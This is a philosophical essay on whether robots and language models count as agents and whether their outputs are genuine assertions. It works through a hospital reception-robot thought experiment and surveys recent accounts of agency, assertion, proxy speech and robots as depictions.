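Even if neither the facts about the errand robot nor the current meaning of "agent" settles whether the robot is an agent, we can still ask how people should use the word. Some philosophers want a flexible concept that covers many kinds and degrees of agency, and others want to reserve the word for fewer things. Some social scientists think both groups focus on the wrong thing, because whether something is an agent depends on how others treat it.

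### Philosophers, technologists and the adult human

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue for keeping "agency" flexible. They think philosophers and technologists have made opposite mistakes about machines. Philosophers usually take the typical adult human as their model of an agent, and many conclude that it is a confusion to call a machine an agent. Kenneth Himma, for example, argues that an agent needs mental states, such as beliefs and intentions, that can cause its actions, and that having these states requires consciousness.

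Technologists tend to look only at behaviour, which leaves no important difference between people and machines. One AI textbook lists worms, thermostats, aeroplanes and countries as agents. Critics use "stochastic parrot" for a language model that strings likely words together without understanding them. In December 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, applied the term to people, tweeting "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u".

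Symons and Abumusab reject threshold accounts partly on empirical grounds:

1. Young children, chimpanzees and people with some cognitive disabilities can act intentionally.
2. Some of them don't meet the standards of rationality that we apply to typical adults.
3. So an account that requires those standards leaves out agents we already recognise.

A toddler may grab another child's toy because she wants to play with it, even though she can't appreciate the consequences. Cases like this count against demanding accounts of agency such as Davidson's. They don't show that every threshold is wrong, because an easier test could count toddlers and chimpanzees as agents, and Frankfurt's test counts even a spider.

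They also have an argument about method, which applies to easy thresholds too:

1. To judge what a machine has done, we need to know which decisions it made and how well it copes in different settings.
2. A single line between agents and everything else puts machines with very different abilities on the same side.
3. So a single line is a poor tool for the ethics of technology.

Their main examples are cars. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply pressure on a wheel faster than any driver could, so we can't hold the driver responsible for each adjustment. A self-driving car may be very good at controlling its position and speed but poor at working out what people expect of it. When an ambulance needs to pass on a narrow street in Lisbon, pedestrians might expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement, but doing so could alarm people in San Francisco. Symons and Abumusab would say such a car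 has a lot of spatial agency and little or no social agency. After a crash, investigators have to separate the software's decisions from the driver's, and calling the car "not an agent" doesn't help them do that.

The errand robot could perform just as unevenly. It might steer around a trolley perfectly, then roll between a doctor and the family she is giving bad news to.

A defender of thresholds can accept all this and still deny that the car is an agent. The investigators need a record of what the software detected and when it braked, and they can read that record without using the word "agent". The argument is a good reason to describe machines in detail, but a much weaker reason to call what we describe "agency".

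### What would a flexible concept exclude?

A more serious worry is that almost anything might have some kind of agency to some degree. Symons and Abumusab do set a lower limit, although it is a low one. They adopt the three conditions for minimal agency that Barandiaran and his colleagues proposed, and use them to distinguish a gliding bird from a cloud. The cloud's own physical properties and the surrounding air determine where it goes. The bird makes small movements that alter its path, and it can make them at some times and not at others.

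Tying agency to social practice may not exclude many machines. Proponents argue that a chatbot is a distinct participant in a conversation, that its internal constraints shape the exchange, and that it follows norms. DeepMind, for example, gave its chatbot Sparrow 23 rules for ethical conversation. The language-model robot would count as an agent for the same reasons. But a telephone menu that tells callers to press 1 for appointments is also distinct from the caller, follows its designers' rules and controls the conversation more strictly than any chatbot. If the menu qualifies, the recorded robot probably does too, and the concept no longer separates a machine that composes replies from one that plays a recording.

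Symons and Abumusab could reply that the menu doesn't adjust to anything, since the same key always gets the same response. They could add that we can say how little agency the menu has, and what kind. This reply makes the concept usable again, but calling something an "agent" then tells us very little. Most of the information is in the words we add, such as "social" or "minimal".

### Reserving the word for fewer things

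Van Lier made a similar complaint about Floridi and Sanders in 2023. They begin with a notion of agency that covers both a man, Jan, and an earthquake, because both change their surroundings. Van Lier points out that we already have the words "cause" and "force" for what Jan and the earthquake have in common. The complaint isn't entirely fair, since Floridi and Sanders go on to require adaptability, which an earthquake lacks. But it does apply to anyone who stops at the broad notion. In outline, van Lier's case is this:

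1. A word helps us sort things only if it marks a difference that other words don't already mark.
2. In the broad sense, "agent" marks nothing that "cause" doesn't.
3. If we reserve "agent" for systems that things can be up to, it marks the difference between being actively involved in a change and merely causing it.
4. So AI researchers should use "agent" in the narrower sense.

For this to help, we have to be able to tell when something is up to a machine. Van Lier borrows an answer from the philosopher Helen Steward, who holds that agents *settle* things. An animal has to eat, but it settles when to eat, which route to take to the food and how fast to eat. Van Lier combines this with Edmund Husserl's idea of "indeterminate determinability". Your characteristic style lets people who know you predict roughly what you will do, but you can always depart from it.

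A language model seems to fit this description. Its training makes some words much more likely than others, and the software usually selects among them partly at random. But a loaded die is also unpredictable within limits, even though nothing is up to the die. Van Lier thinks there are arguments on both sides and asks whether a language model can choose not to respond.

A critic could say that a test isn't much use if its inventor can't tell what passes it, and that "up to" and "settle" are no clearer than "agent". Van Lier answers that the narrow sense leads to useful questions, such as whether self-driving laboratories act autonomously or are an advanced form of automation. In these laboratories, an AI system generates hypotheses, then designs and runs experiments on robotic equipment. They do work that only researchers could do before, but the equipment and the usual methods fix most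 of their options in advance. The question of their autonomy wouldn't come up if every system that changes something were an agent.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) made a more definite proposal in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. In their model, an agent's accessible history, adaptive repertoire and environment always influence its actions and goals, which also influence those three factors. The errand robot comes fairly close to fitting this model if it records where visitors get lost and uses those records to decide where to wait. If the language-model robot forgets each conversation afterwards, it has hardly any history of its own.

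### Does AI only appear to act?

Van Lier narrows the word but leaves open whether language models are agents. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, conclude that current AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. A basic agent pursues its own aims, adapts to its circumstances and acts without constant direction.
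2. Current AI systems pursue objectives that people gave them, don't learn from experience while in use and only react to prompts.
3. So current AI systems aren't basic agents, even if they look like agents.

Formosa and colleagues think AI is even further from autonomous agency, which requires a person to choose among worthwhile options according to values that are her own and that she can examine. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values on a system that it can't critically revise. The comparison may support their point about autonomy, but it doesn't help show that AI lacks agency, because people whose values come from oppression still act.

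The premise about objectives also has a problem. Evolution gave the bacterium its aim of survival, so if an aim from outside can't be a system's own, the bacterium isn't a basic agent either. Formosa and colleagues could reply that the source of an aim matters less than whether the system has something at stake, as a bacterium does and the errand robot doesn't. This is a good reply, but it assumes the strict account's requirement that a minimal agent maintain itself, and it gives people who reject that requirement no new reason to accept it.

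They also say that when we take the intentional stance towards AI, its goals are more apparent than real. Dennett wouldn't draw this contrast in the same way, because he thinks a system that passes his test has goals.

### Which objections depend on the date?

Some of these premises concern how people build machines in general, while others concern what machines could do in a particular year. Van Lier argued in 2023 that ChatGPT wasn't an independent agent because a user had to give it the right prompt, check the result and correct it. The user and the program produced the text together, with the user in charge. Van Lier specified that this described the situation at the time.

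In *Interrogating artificial agency* (January 2025), Wong notes that philosophers usually start with a healthy adult, whom everyone accepts as an agent, and ask which of her movements are actions. With AI, we first have to ask whether the system can act at all. Wong thinks we should look at both its behaviour and its internal structure. If we rely on behaviour alone, we are likely to see agency where there isn't any, as when a visitor credits the operated robot with its own replies. If we rely on structure alone, we may wrongly assume that all agents must be built like us.

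The evidence for ChatGPT was mixed. In tests that Wong cites, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real people. Its training with reinforcement learning also seemed to count in favour of agency. But it did badly on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. In humans, a general ability such as conversation depends on more specific abilities such as abstract reasoning. ChatGPT seemed to have the general ability without the specific ones, which Wong took as a reason for doubt.

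This evidence was already going out of date when the paper appeared. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored far above earlier models on Chollet's puzzles.

High scores don't prove agency, any more than AlphaFold's success with proteins does. But low scores on these puzzles are no longer a reason to doubt that the best systems are agents. Wong's other reason for doubt was that we don't understand how the structure of these models produces their abilities, and better scores don't change that.

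The table shows how the main premises apply to more recent systems.

| Premise | Source | What it concerns | Systems of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People set the system's objectives | Formosa and colleagues | How people design machines | Still true of the main objectives, though systems choose many of the steps |
| The system can't critically revise its values | Formosa and colleagues | AI systems so far | Unsettled: a system can discuss its values, but this doesn't show that it can revise them |
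| The system has no body | Formosa and colleagues | Chatbots | False of robots, though wheels alone don't give a robot anything at stake |
| The system doesn't learn while in use | Formosa and colleagues | A language model without a memory | False of a system that stores what happens and uses it later, even if the model stays the same |
| The system does nothing without a prompt | van Lier, Formosa and colleagues | Chatbots of about 2023 | Much weaker: one request can start a long series of steps, and a standing instruction can replace repeated requests |
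| A user checks and corrects the result | van Lier | How people used ChatGPT in 2023 | False of a system that completes a task by itself, such as buying a cinema ticket |
| The system does badly on abstract puzzles | Wong | Models before o3 | False of the best models on Chollet's original puzzles |

The errand robot has a body and a memory, approaches people without being prompted each time, and works without anyone checking each reply. The case against its agency therefore rests mainly on where its goals and values come from and whether it has anything at stake. Making the robot more capable wouldn't answer these objections. Engineers would have to build a different kind of machine, which Formosa and colleagues don't rule out.

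### Agency as a social status

All these arguments place agency in the machine. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle think it depends instead on relations between people and the things they deal with. They criticise the philosophers who defend thresholds, and also Symons and Abumusab, whose division of agency into dimensions still treats it as something that an individual has.

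Suppose two hospitals install identical errand robots. Staff at one hospital accept the robot's reports and hold it to account for its mistakes, while staff at the other treat it as equipment. If agency is an inner capacity, the two robots have the same amount of it, but if agency is a standing within a social practice, one may be an agent and the other not. On the social view, examining a robot would not show whether it is an agent, just as examining a person's body does not show whether she is a guest.

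We can reconstruct the argument of Timaite and Castelle in four steps:

1. People distinguish agents from other things partly by deciding whom or what to hold to account.
2. They make this distinction differently depending on the observer, the situation and the culture.
3. There is no property inside the individual that they are all trying to detect.
4. So agency is a status that people attribute, and a machine can't have an increasing quantity of it.

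Some of Timaite and Castelle's evidence comes from the study of language. In certain languages, the word for "boy" takes a different form in "the boy threw the rock" than in "the boy fell". In Samoan, such forms sometimes indicate whom the speaker sees as an agent. English speakers can easily leave the agent out, as in "The visitor was sent to the wrong floor." Timaite and Castelle also cite a study in which some people who talked with a chatbot came to see it as agent-like, and others didn't.

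This evidence supports the first two premises but not the third. People in different places may also disagree about which mushrooms are poisonous, but that doesn't make being poisonous a social status. We would need a separate reason to think there is nothing in the machine for people to be right or wrong about.

Timaite and Castelle particularly object to claims that AI systems have "increasing agency". They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency isn't a quantity anyone can measure. In their view, only people's readiness to attribute agency to machines has increased. They warn that this way of talking helps companies, which may be able to shift blame onto their products.

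That is a good reason to be wary when a company calls its product an agent, but the claim can be true even if it suits the company. Someone who says that AI agency is increasing may only mean that systems complete longer tasks with less supervision, which we can check. Ahearn's objection is stronger against a single agency score than against an agency profile, which avoids some of the problem by keeping the dimensions separate.

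### Can a practice be wrong about what is an agent?

Suppose every visitor treats the operated robot as an agent. They thank it, argue with it and complain about its mistakes. Then they find the operator in the back room and realise they were wrong about what was answering them. If being an agent were only a matter of being treated as one, they wouldn't have been wrong.

People can also fail to recognize agents. Slaveholding societies denied enslaved people much of the standing they gave to others, but enslaved people were agents before the practice changed.

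Symons and Abumusab also deny that users' or developers' opinions could settle whether a chatbot is an agent. They point out that developers may be surprised by the role their systems come to play. They also mention a user who told a therapy chatbot, "I know you are not real," but still thanked it and wanted to send it pictures of a family trip to Disneyland. It isn't obvious whether this user treated the chatbot as an agent.

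Timaite and Castelle could reply that a practice is more than the opinions of the people present. A forged banknote is still a forgery even if it fools every shopkeeper in town, because the practice of using money includes rules about which notes are genuine. Our practice of holding agents to account likewise includes finding out who chose the words, so the visitors made a mistake by the standards of their own practice.

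This reply explains how practices can correct themselves, but it also makes agency depend on inner capacities again. To apply the rule about who chose the words, we have to find out how the machine produced them, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the machine. Even if a practice determines which capacities matter for agency, it can't determine whether a robot has them.

Their worry about companies raises a further difficulty. If a company persuaded everyone to treat its robot as an accountable agent, the robot would seem to have become one, and it would be hard to say that the company had misled anybody. Timaite and Castelle can answer that a society doesn't have to go along with this. They adopt the term "social licensing" from the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues, who study how people come to treat AI as an accountable agent. A regulator could refuse to license any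 robot in this way, however capable it was. But the regulator would need reasons, and some would probably be about what robots can and can't do.

### Are they disagreeing about robots?

Some of this dispute belongs to *conceptual engineering*, the practice of assessing our concepts and trying to improve them. A conceptual engineer asks what we need the word "agent" for and which meaning would serve that purpose best, as well as what it means now. Astronomers did something similar in 2006 when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Pluto hadn't changed, but they had discovered other objects like it and needed a way to classify them.

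The proposals for "agent" also have different purposes. Symons and Abumusab want to understand how machines affect social life, van Lier wants to sort AI systems for research, and Timaite and Castelle want to keep companies accountable. All of them could agree that the errand robot finds its own way, that the hospital gave it its main goal and that some visitors thank it. The hospital's engineers could even use "agent" in a narrow sense to describe the robot's design while its lawyers refused to use the word. This would cause trouble only if someone moved from one use to another without noticing, for instance by arguing that the robot must be to blame because the engineers call it an agent.

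But we can't choose just any meaning. If someone asks whether the errand robot is an agent and we define an agent as a machine with wheels, we have changed the subject. P. F. Strawson made this kind of objection to Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to replace inexact everyday concepts with exact ones. A new meaning of "agent" should still help us distinguish what something does from what merely happens to it. The narrow and flexible proposals are both meant to do this. The social proposal changes the concept the most because it gives up the idea that whether something can act is a fact about that thing, though it keeps the connection between agency and accountability.

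Choosing a purpose for the word doesn't settle every disagreement either. Formosa and colleagues think the errand robot's goal isn't really its own, while Dennett would say it has a goal if ascribing one captures a real pattern in what it does. They disagree about what it takes to have a goal, and they would still disagree if everyone stopped using the word "agent".

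## Who, if anyone, answers when a robot answers a question?

We may get further by asking a narrower question, whether the robot answered the visitor when she asked where the pharmacy was. Answering is one kind of action, and philosophers of language have worked out in some detail what it involves.

The word "answer" is loose, since even a map on the wall can answer someone's question. Three things usually happen together at a reception desk, and we need to separate them:

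- *Producing fitting words*: sounds come out that would make sense as a reply.
- *Conveying information*: the visitor ends up knowing where the pharmacy is.
- *Performing the speech act of answering*: a speech act is something done by saying something, such as promising, asserting or answering.

Suppose a man next to the desk is practising English from a phrasebook and happens to read out "Second floor, on the left" just after the visitor asks her question. His words fit the question and, if true, may help her find the pharmacy, but he hasn't answered her. A receptionist who lies to her has answered her, even though the answer is false.

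All four robots produce fitting words and convey information, as long as the directions are correct. The dispute is about the speech act. Most of the debate about machines concerns *assertion*, or stating that something is so. Assertion is the relevant act here because "Second floor, on the left" is short for "The pharmacy is on the second floor, on the left."

### What turns words into an answer

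The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes descriptive accounts of assertion from normative ones, which treat norms as essential to the practice. The best-known descriptive idea comes from Paul Grice, who in 1957 explained meaning by what a speaker intends. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) sets out his conditions for assertion. The speaker must intend the hearer to believe something, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because she recognises it.

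A porter who drops pharmacy leaflets on the stairs, hoping that visitors will work out the way, hasn't told them anything, because he doesn't want them to notice his plan. He also hasn't told a visitor anything if he opens a door and lets her see the pharmacy. She may know what he is doing, but she believes the pharmacy is there because she can see it. The employee who types "Second floor, on the left" meets all three conditions.

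Grice's conditions may be too strict for people. Williams and Bayne cite evidence that adults in conversation often rely on rough shortcuts instead of working out what the other person thinks. A tired receptionist giving the same directions for the fiftieth time may not intend the visitor to recognize her intentions, but she has surely answered.

A normative account handles the tired receptionist better. On this account, someone who asserts something takes responsibility for its truth. Other people can expect the speaker to defend the claim if challenged, give reasons for believing it, avoid contradicting it a moment later and withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong. The receptionist has taken on these responsibilities whether or not she was paying attention. The man with the phrasebook hasn't, so if the visitor comes back to complain, he can fairly say that he wasn't talking to her.

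### The case that machines assert nothing

Ants could by chance trace a true sentence in the sand, and nobody would think they had stated it. Williams and Bayne use this example to explain why many philosophers deny that chatbots assert anything. The four objections they collect are that chatbots don't understand their words, don't have beliefs and intentions, can't keep track of what others think, and don't stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion.

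The recorded robot and the machine in the operated version lack all of these things. For the language-model robot and the errand robot, the first three objections depend on what happens inside the model, which researchers have begun to study. Williams and Bayne describe work in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity in two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and vice versa. Todd and colleagues found internal states that seem to stand for a task, such as translating from English into Spanish, and could start or interrupt the task by altering those states.

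These states resemble beliefs and intentions in some ways. But an intention to translate is very different from an intention that this visitor should believe something because she recognises that one wants her to. Grice's account depends on the ability to reason about other people's thoughts, and tests of that ability in models gave unreliable results at the time. All these findings concern models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show what a newer model in a hospital lobby could do.

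The opposite case starts from the behaviour of advanced chatbots, which defend, explain and retract their statements fairly well and switch between stating, asking, warning and telling stories. Williams and Bayne also point out that people who complain about chatbots "hallucinating" assume that some outputs present things as facts, since nobody makes this complaint about a short story.

We can test this at the desk by having the visitor ask, "Are you sure the pharmacy is there?" The recorded robot repeats its sentence because she said "pharmacy". It would do the same if she said that the pharmacy had burned down, so the repetition doesn't show that it stands by its claim. The language-model robot could refer her to the floor plan, and could correct itself if she told it that the pharmacy had moved. But if it also gave up a correct answer whenever anyone sounded doubtful, we would have less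 reason to think it had ever committed itself to one.

Mallory, one of the philosophers who deny that chatbots make assertions, thinks they seem to because people who talk to them are playing a game of make-believe. In his view, the chatbot is a prop in that game, as a cardboard box can be when children pretend it is a fire engine. He sees no deep difference in this respect between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. Williams and Bayne find that hard to accept, because a chatbot seems closer than a calculator to a human speaker, both in how it works and in how it sounds.

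### Speaking for the hospital

A father sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's. Williams and Bayne report that Nickel used this case in 2013 to argue that a machine can play a substantial part in speech while the ultimate responsibility lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Green and Michel later gave the example of a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. The department implicitly endorses the system's output and so speaks through it.

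Williams and Bayne object that this doesn't work for a general-purpose chatbot, because there is no obvious person or organisation whose statement it is delivering. The objection is much weaker for the robot at the reception desk, because the hospital put it there to give directions and visitors have good reason to take those directions as the hospital's.

They take a further objection from Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025). Someone who reads out a script for another person is just a conduit. A spokesperson who chooses her own words makes her own assertions about what her principal thinks, so she needs the abilities any speaker needs. If the machine is a conduit, the proxy account leaves out what makes a language model different from a recording. If it is more like a spokesperson, we still have to ask whether it can assert.

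The recorded robot is clearly a conduit. Whoever stored the sentence was speaking for the hospital, much like the person who ordered the corridor signs. In the operated version, the machine is a conduit for the employee, and the employee is a spokesperson for the hospital. She can use her own judgement, for instance by telling a visitor on crutches about the lift first.

The language-model robot doesn't fit either description well. It isn't reading a script, since nobody at the hospital has seen the sentence it composes. But the hospital might be committed to the sentence even if the robot isn't a spokesperson. Someone who agrees to pay whatever the taxi meter shows has committed himself to a figure he doesn't know yet, and the meter isn't a party to the agreement. The hospital could likewise commit itself in advance to the directions the robot gives.

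The view that the hospital asserts what its robot says works best if asserting means taking responsibility. It fits Grice's account less well, because nobody at the hospital had the particular visitor or sentence in mind. Arguably, the hospital intends visitors to believe whatever directions the robot gives, but that intention covers only the robot's assigned task. If the robot told a visitor that the pharmacist had just resigned, the hospital might have to correct the claim, but it would be odd to say that the hospital had asserted it.

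Arora's version of the proxy account also covers talking clocks and thermometers. Williams and Bayne count this against it, since they want to know what is special about advanced chatbots. The objection matters less to a visitor who wants to know who is answerable for the directions a robot gives her, because the answer can be the same whether the robot plays a recording or uses a language model.

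### Having something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn set two requirements for a machine to make assertions in its own right. Its outputs must have *descriptive functions*, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the people it deals with must be able to *sanction* it.

A language model that has only learned to predict text does not meet the requirement about function. Given "Where is the pharmacy?", it might continue with "Where is the train station?", as a phrasebook would, and still be doing what it was trained to do. Butlin and Viebahn think that further training for correctness may give a model's outputs the function of being true. A model in a hospital lobby would probably have had such training.

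According to Williams and Bayne, a speaker is open to sanction when people keep track of how credible it is, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate why the last condition matters with a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report a wrong reading. The thermometer responds to its reputation, in a sense, but it isn't asserting anything about the weather, because losing credibility isn't bad for it.

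The recorded robot doesn't respond to complaints. We could easily turn the errand robot into the thermometer on wheels by having it double-check the floor plan after visitors report a mistake, but on this view it still wouldn't assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, before losing credibility could be bad for it.

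Butlin and Viebahn require only that a speaker be *capable* of being sanctioned. A tourist who is leaving town tonight meets this requirement when she tells a stranger the way to the station, even if she doesn't care whether people there trust her, because a bad reputation could damage her interests elsewhere. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the notion of interests, which they don't define. Whether a robot has anything at stake is also what separated the stricter accounts of minimal agency from the looser ones.

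The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that two identical texts can deserve different reactions if different thought processes produced them. Its author also wants anyone who publicly asserts something to stake some reputation on it. The four robots all produce the same sentence, but different parties risk their reputations. If the answer is wrong, the employee's reputation may suffer in the version an employee operates. In the other three, any loss falls on the hospital or the robot's manufacturer.

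Freiman and Miller set a much lower standard in 2018, when they proposed that many machines give "quasi-testimony". According to Williams and Bayne, this requires that the machine was designed to produce its output in a way that sufficiently resembles testimony, and that the output meets a standard similar to those we apply to human testimony. Loudspeaker announcements and the time stamps on digital photographs both qualify. The recorded robot would therefore qualify if its sentence was accurate. Freiman and Miller seem to regard quasi-testimony as genuine testimony, though of a different kind from ours. Someone who thinks testimony requires a person to vouch for it can agree with all their facts about time stamps and still deny that time stamps are testimony.

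### Can a robot partly answer?

A parent asks a toddler what she did today, and she says, "Zoo!" She may not fully understand the question, and she probably has no intentions about her parent's beliefs. But she doesn't belong in the same category as the ants. Williams and Bayne call what she does *proto-assertion*. A proto-asserter has only some of the features of assertion, or has them to a limited degree, like a child who can manage a few steps but is still learning to walk.

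Williams and Bayne think chatbots are proto-asserters too. A chatbot may partly understand its words, have something like beliefs and follow many of the norms of assertion. On this view, we should expect the mixed result from Butlin and Viebahn's conditions. They resist extending the idea to the self-correcting thermometer, because it can't explain its readings or switch from stating to asking. For the same reasons, the recorded robot isn't a proto-asserter.

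Green and Michel reject the idea of a partial speech act. They think asserting and promising are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". They seem to be right about responsibility in many ordinary cases. The hospital, for example, either takes responsibility for the directions or it doesn't. But understanding and the ability to follow other people's thoughts clearly come in degrees, and if assertion depends on them, it is hard to see how it could begin all at once.

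Proto-assertion raises the problem of comparing profiles again. A chatbot is much better than a toddler at explaining its statements, but the toddler may be ahead in other ways. Williams and Bayne leave open which is closer to full assertion, though they suspect it is the toddler. The study of assertion, like the study of agency, provides no way to weigh one feature against another.

### The robot as a puppet

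So far, the possible speakers have been the machine and the people behind it. Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, add a third, the imaginary character that the robot depicts. They want to explain why people chat with social robots and feel sorry for them even though they know that the robots are machines. They argue that people treat a social robot as a *depiction* of a social agent, as they treat a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy.

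In their view, we can look at any depiction in three ways. Someone can point at Michelangelo's *David* and truthfully say, "That's marble from Carrara," "That's a statue by Michelangelo," or "That's David," meaning the man getting ready to fight Goliath. The reception robot can likewise be seen as a machine made of metal and plastic, a prop that depicts a receptionist, or the receptionist it depicts. The parts of each correspond, so a sound from the loudspeaker counts as the receptionist's voice.

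We imagine ourselves in another place when we look at a painting or watch a play, but with a puppet or a robot we imagine that the character is here with us. When a visitor asks the robot at the desk for directions, the machine produces the sounds "Second floor, on the left", while in the pretence the receptionist tells the visitor where to go. The visitor can get absorbed in the conversation and still understand that the robot is a machine, just as a theatre audience can be horrified by a stabbing on stage and still know that nobody has been hurt.

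One of Clark and Fischer's examples is a conversation between three Danish adults and a robot called Smooth. When Smooth said "Cheers!", one of the adults, called Beth in the paper, lifted her glass and said "Cheers" back, although the robot had no arms to lift a glass with. She also broke off to talk to a friend in Danish, a language the robot hadn't used, which would have been rude in front of a person. Her friends saw what she was doing and didn't join in.

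People vary in the same way with a robot receptionist. Clark and Fischer describe a study by Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi in which members of the public typed messages to a robot at the entrance to a university building. About half began with a greeting, and they were also more polite and more likely to make small talk. The others went straight to their questions, as if they were using an information kiosk. In other studies, the share of people who returned a robot's greeting ranged from 40 per cent for a robotic wheelchair to 97 per cent for a humanoid robot that offered to shake hands.

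There are also people responsible for the character. Clark and Fischer compare a social robot to Susan, who serves customers at a bakery. If she cheats a customer, the customer may blame her but hold the bakery legally responsible, because she works on its authority. They think people see most social robots similarly, as acting for a principal.

Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, objects to the comparison because Susan can stop serving for a moment and chat about her school days on her own account, while a robot never acts on its own authority. He also expected the link to the people in charge to weaken as systems improved, and gave the example of GPT-3, a 2020 language model whose outputs had only a thin causal connection to anyone's decisions. The language-model robot composes its replies in much the same way, so the hospital has real but rather general authority over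 it.

### Three replies to "Who answered?"

On Clark and Fischer's account, a visitor who asks who answered her could get three replies: the machine produced the words, the character told her the way, and the hospital is responsible for what she heard. All three can be true, because each describes a different part of what happened. In the operated version, the employee is also involved, as a ventriloquist. Clark and Fischer point out that the original Wizard of Oz, after whom researchers named the technique of secretly controlling a robot, claimed to be a ventriloquist.

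The pretence works well for some remarks. If the employee types, "I've been standing here since the building opened," the character says this, and the employee isn't lying, any more than an actor lies when he says he is the Prince of Denmark. But the directions are about the real building, and the visitor will follow them.

Clark and Fischer notice that an imagined character can do real things. When the robot Asimo plays football with someone, the ball and the kick are both real. Answering seems different. The ball moves because a plastic foot hits it, whatever anyone imagines, but a true sentence becomes someone's assertion only if someone means it or is responsible for it. We can't hold an imaginary receptionist responsible for anything, so if the visitor has really received an answer, it seems that someone outside the pretence has to be responsible for it. The account explains very well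 why it feels as though the robot answered, but we still need the hospital or the employee to explain how the visitor got an answer she could rely on.

### Do people really pretend?

Clark and Fischer's article appeared with more than two dozen commentaries, many of them critical. Eng, Chi and Gray (2023), in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, compare talking to a robot with visiting a haunted house. Visitors know that the werewolf is an actor, but this makes little difference when he chases them down a dark corridor. Eng and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to switch off a robotic cat that begged them not to. Some participants apologised to the cat and bargained with it, and Eng and colleagues doubt that anyone would do this with a mere representation.

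Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, reply that if people "see" a robot "as" a real agent, it can't actually be one. This doesn't follow, since a visitor can see a human receptionist as a real person and be right. They also define a genuine social agent as a living being that can interact socially with humans. If we accept the definition, no robot is a genuine social agent, but that follows from the definition alone, so we learn nothing about robots.

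Clark and Fischer have a better reply about the emotions. People really cry at sad films while knowing that the characters are fictional, so real feelings towards a robot don't show that people have stopped pretending. Blatter and Weber-Guskar (2023), in *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots as depictions of social agents*, point out that fear of a film monster makes us tense up but doesn't make us run out of the cinema, whereas soldiers have risked their lives to save the robots they worked with. Clark and Fischer answer that fiction sometimes moves people to act too, and mention that Clark shouts "Watch out!" at characters on television. Shouting at a television puts him in no danger, so it is weak evidence about soldiers under fire.

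Other commentators, Förster, Broz and Neerincx, whom Clark and Fischer quote, think people see robots as a separate kind of being rather than as depictions of something else. Clark and Fischer had already argued that we don't need a new category, because everyone has spent thousands of hours with pictures, plays and puppets and can use the same skills on robots.

One of the studies that Clark and Fischer cite could support either side. Ninety children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie. When asked whether it was a living being, 38 per cent wouldn't say yes or no, and some described it as in between, which suggests a new category. But 60 per cent said that Robovie had feelings and 89 per cent said that someone could sell it, which makes sense if "Robovie" sometimes means the character and sometimes the machine.

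The commentators also disagree about whether we need the idea of depiction at all. In *Trait attribution explains human–robot interactions*, Bigman, Surdel and Ferguson (2023) think people simply credit robots with human traits to varying degrees, as they do with pets and strangers. They admit this may not explain why people seem to suspend their disbelief on purpose. According to Stanford News' *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots*, Byron Reeves objected that interpreting a depiction sounds too slow and thoughtful for what people do. Clark replied that his granddaughter could already treat dolls as characters when she was one and a half or two.

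In *The Dorian Gray Refutation*, Bartneck (2023) complains that the theory has so many parts that it would be very hard to test, and that no experiment has yet shown that it predicts people's behaviour better than its rivals. Until someone runs such an experiment, it seems safest to say that some people treat robots as depictions some of the time. Beth and her friends did different things with the same robot within a few minutes.

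None of this settles whether the robot itself is an agent. Even if every visitor was pretending, the robot could both depict an agent and be one. An actor who plays a receptionist, for example, is also a person with her own plans. Clark and Fischer group robots with props, which someone outside the scene controls, rather than with actors. That is right for the operated robot, but nobody steers the errand robot around the trolley, so in this respect it is more like an actor who has been given a part.

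### Did it answer?

The table shows who, on each view, made the statement "The pharmacy is on the second floor, on the left." The language-model robot and the errand robot share a column because the views don't distinguish between them.

| View | Recorded robot | Operated robot | Language-model robot and errand robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intending to be understood: Grice | Nobody at the desk, though someone may have meant it when storing the sentence | The employee | Nobody, unless the model has such intentions |
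| Speaking for a principal: Nickel, Green and Michel | The hospital | The employee, for the hospital | The hospital, if it stands behind the directions |
| Being open to sanction: Butlin and Viebahn | Not the machine | The employee | Not the machine |
| Quasi-testimony: Freiman and Miller | The machine, in its own way | The employee | The machine, in its own way |
| Proto-assertion: Williams and Bayne | Not the machine | The employee | The machine, in part |
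| Depiction: Clark and Fischer | A character, with the hospital responsible | A character, with the employee and the hospital responsible | A character, with the hospital responsible |

For the robot that plays a recording, the question of who answered is at least as clear as the question of whether the robot is an agent. The hospital told the visitor where the pharmacy was, as it might have done with a sign. The robot answered only in the sense in which a time stamp testifies. If the pharmacy moved last week and nobody changed the recording, the hospital has told her something false.

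The narrower question of who answered helps most with the operated robot. To decide whether the robot was an agent, we first had to choose whether the system included the back room. We can say that the employee answered without making that choice, because the employee meant the words and can take them back.

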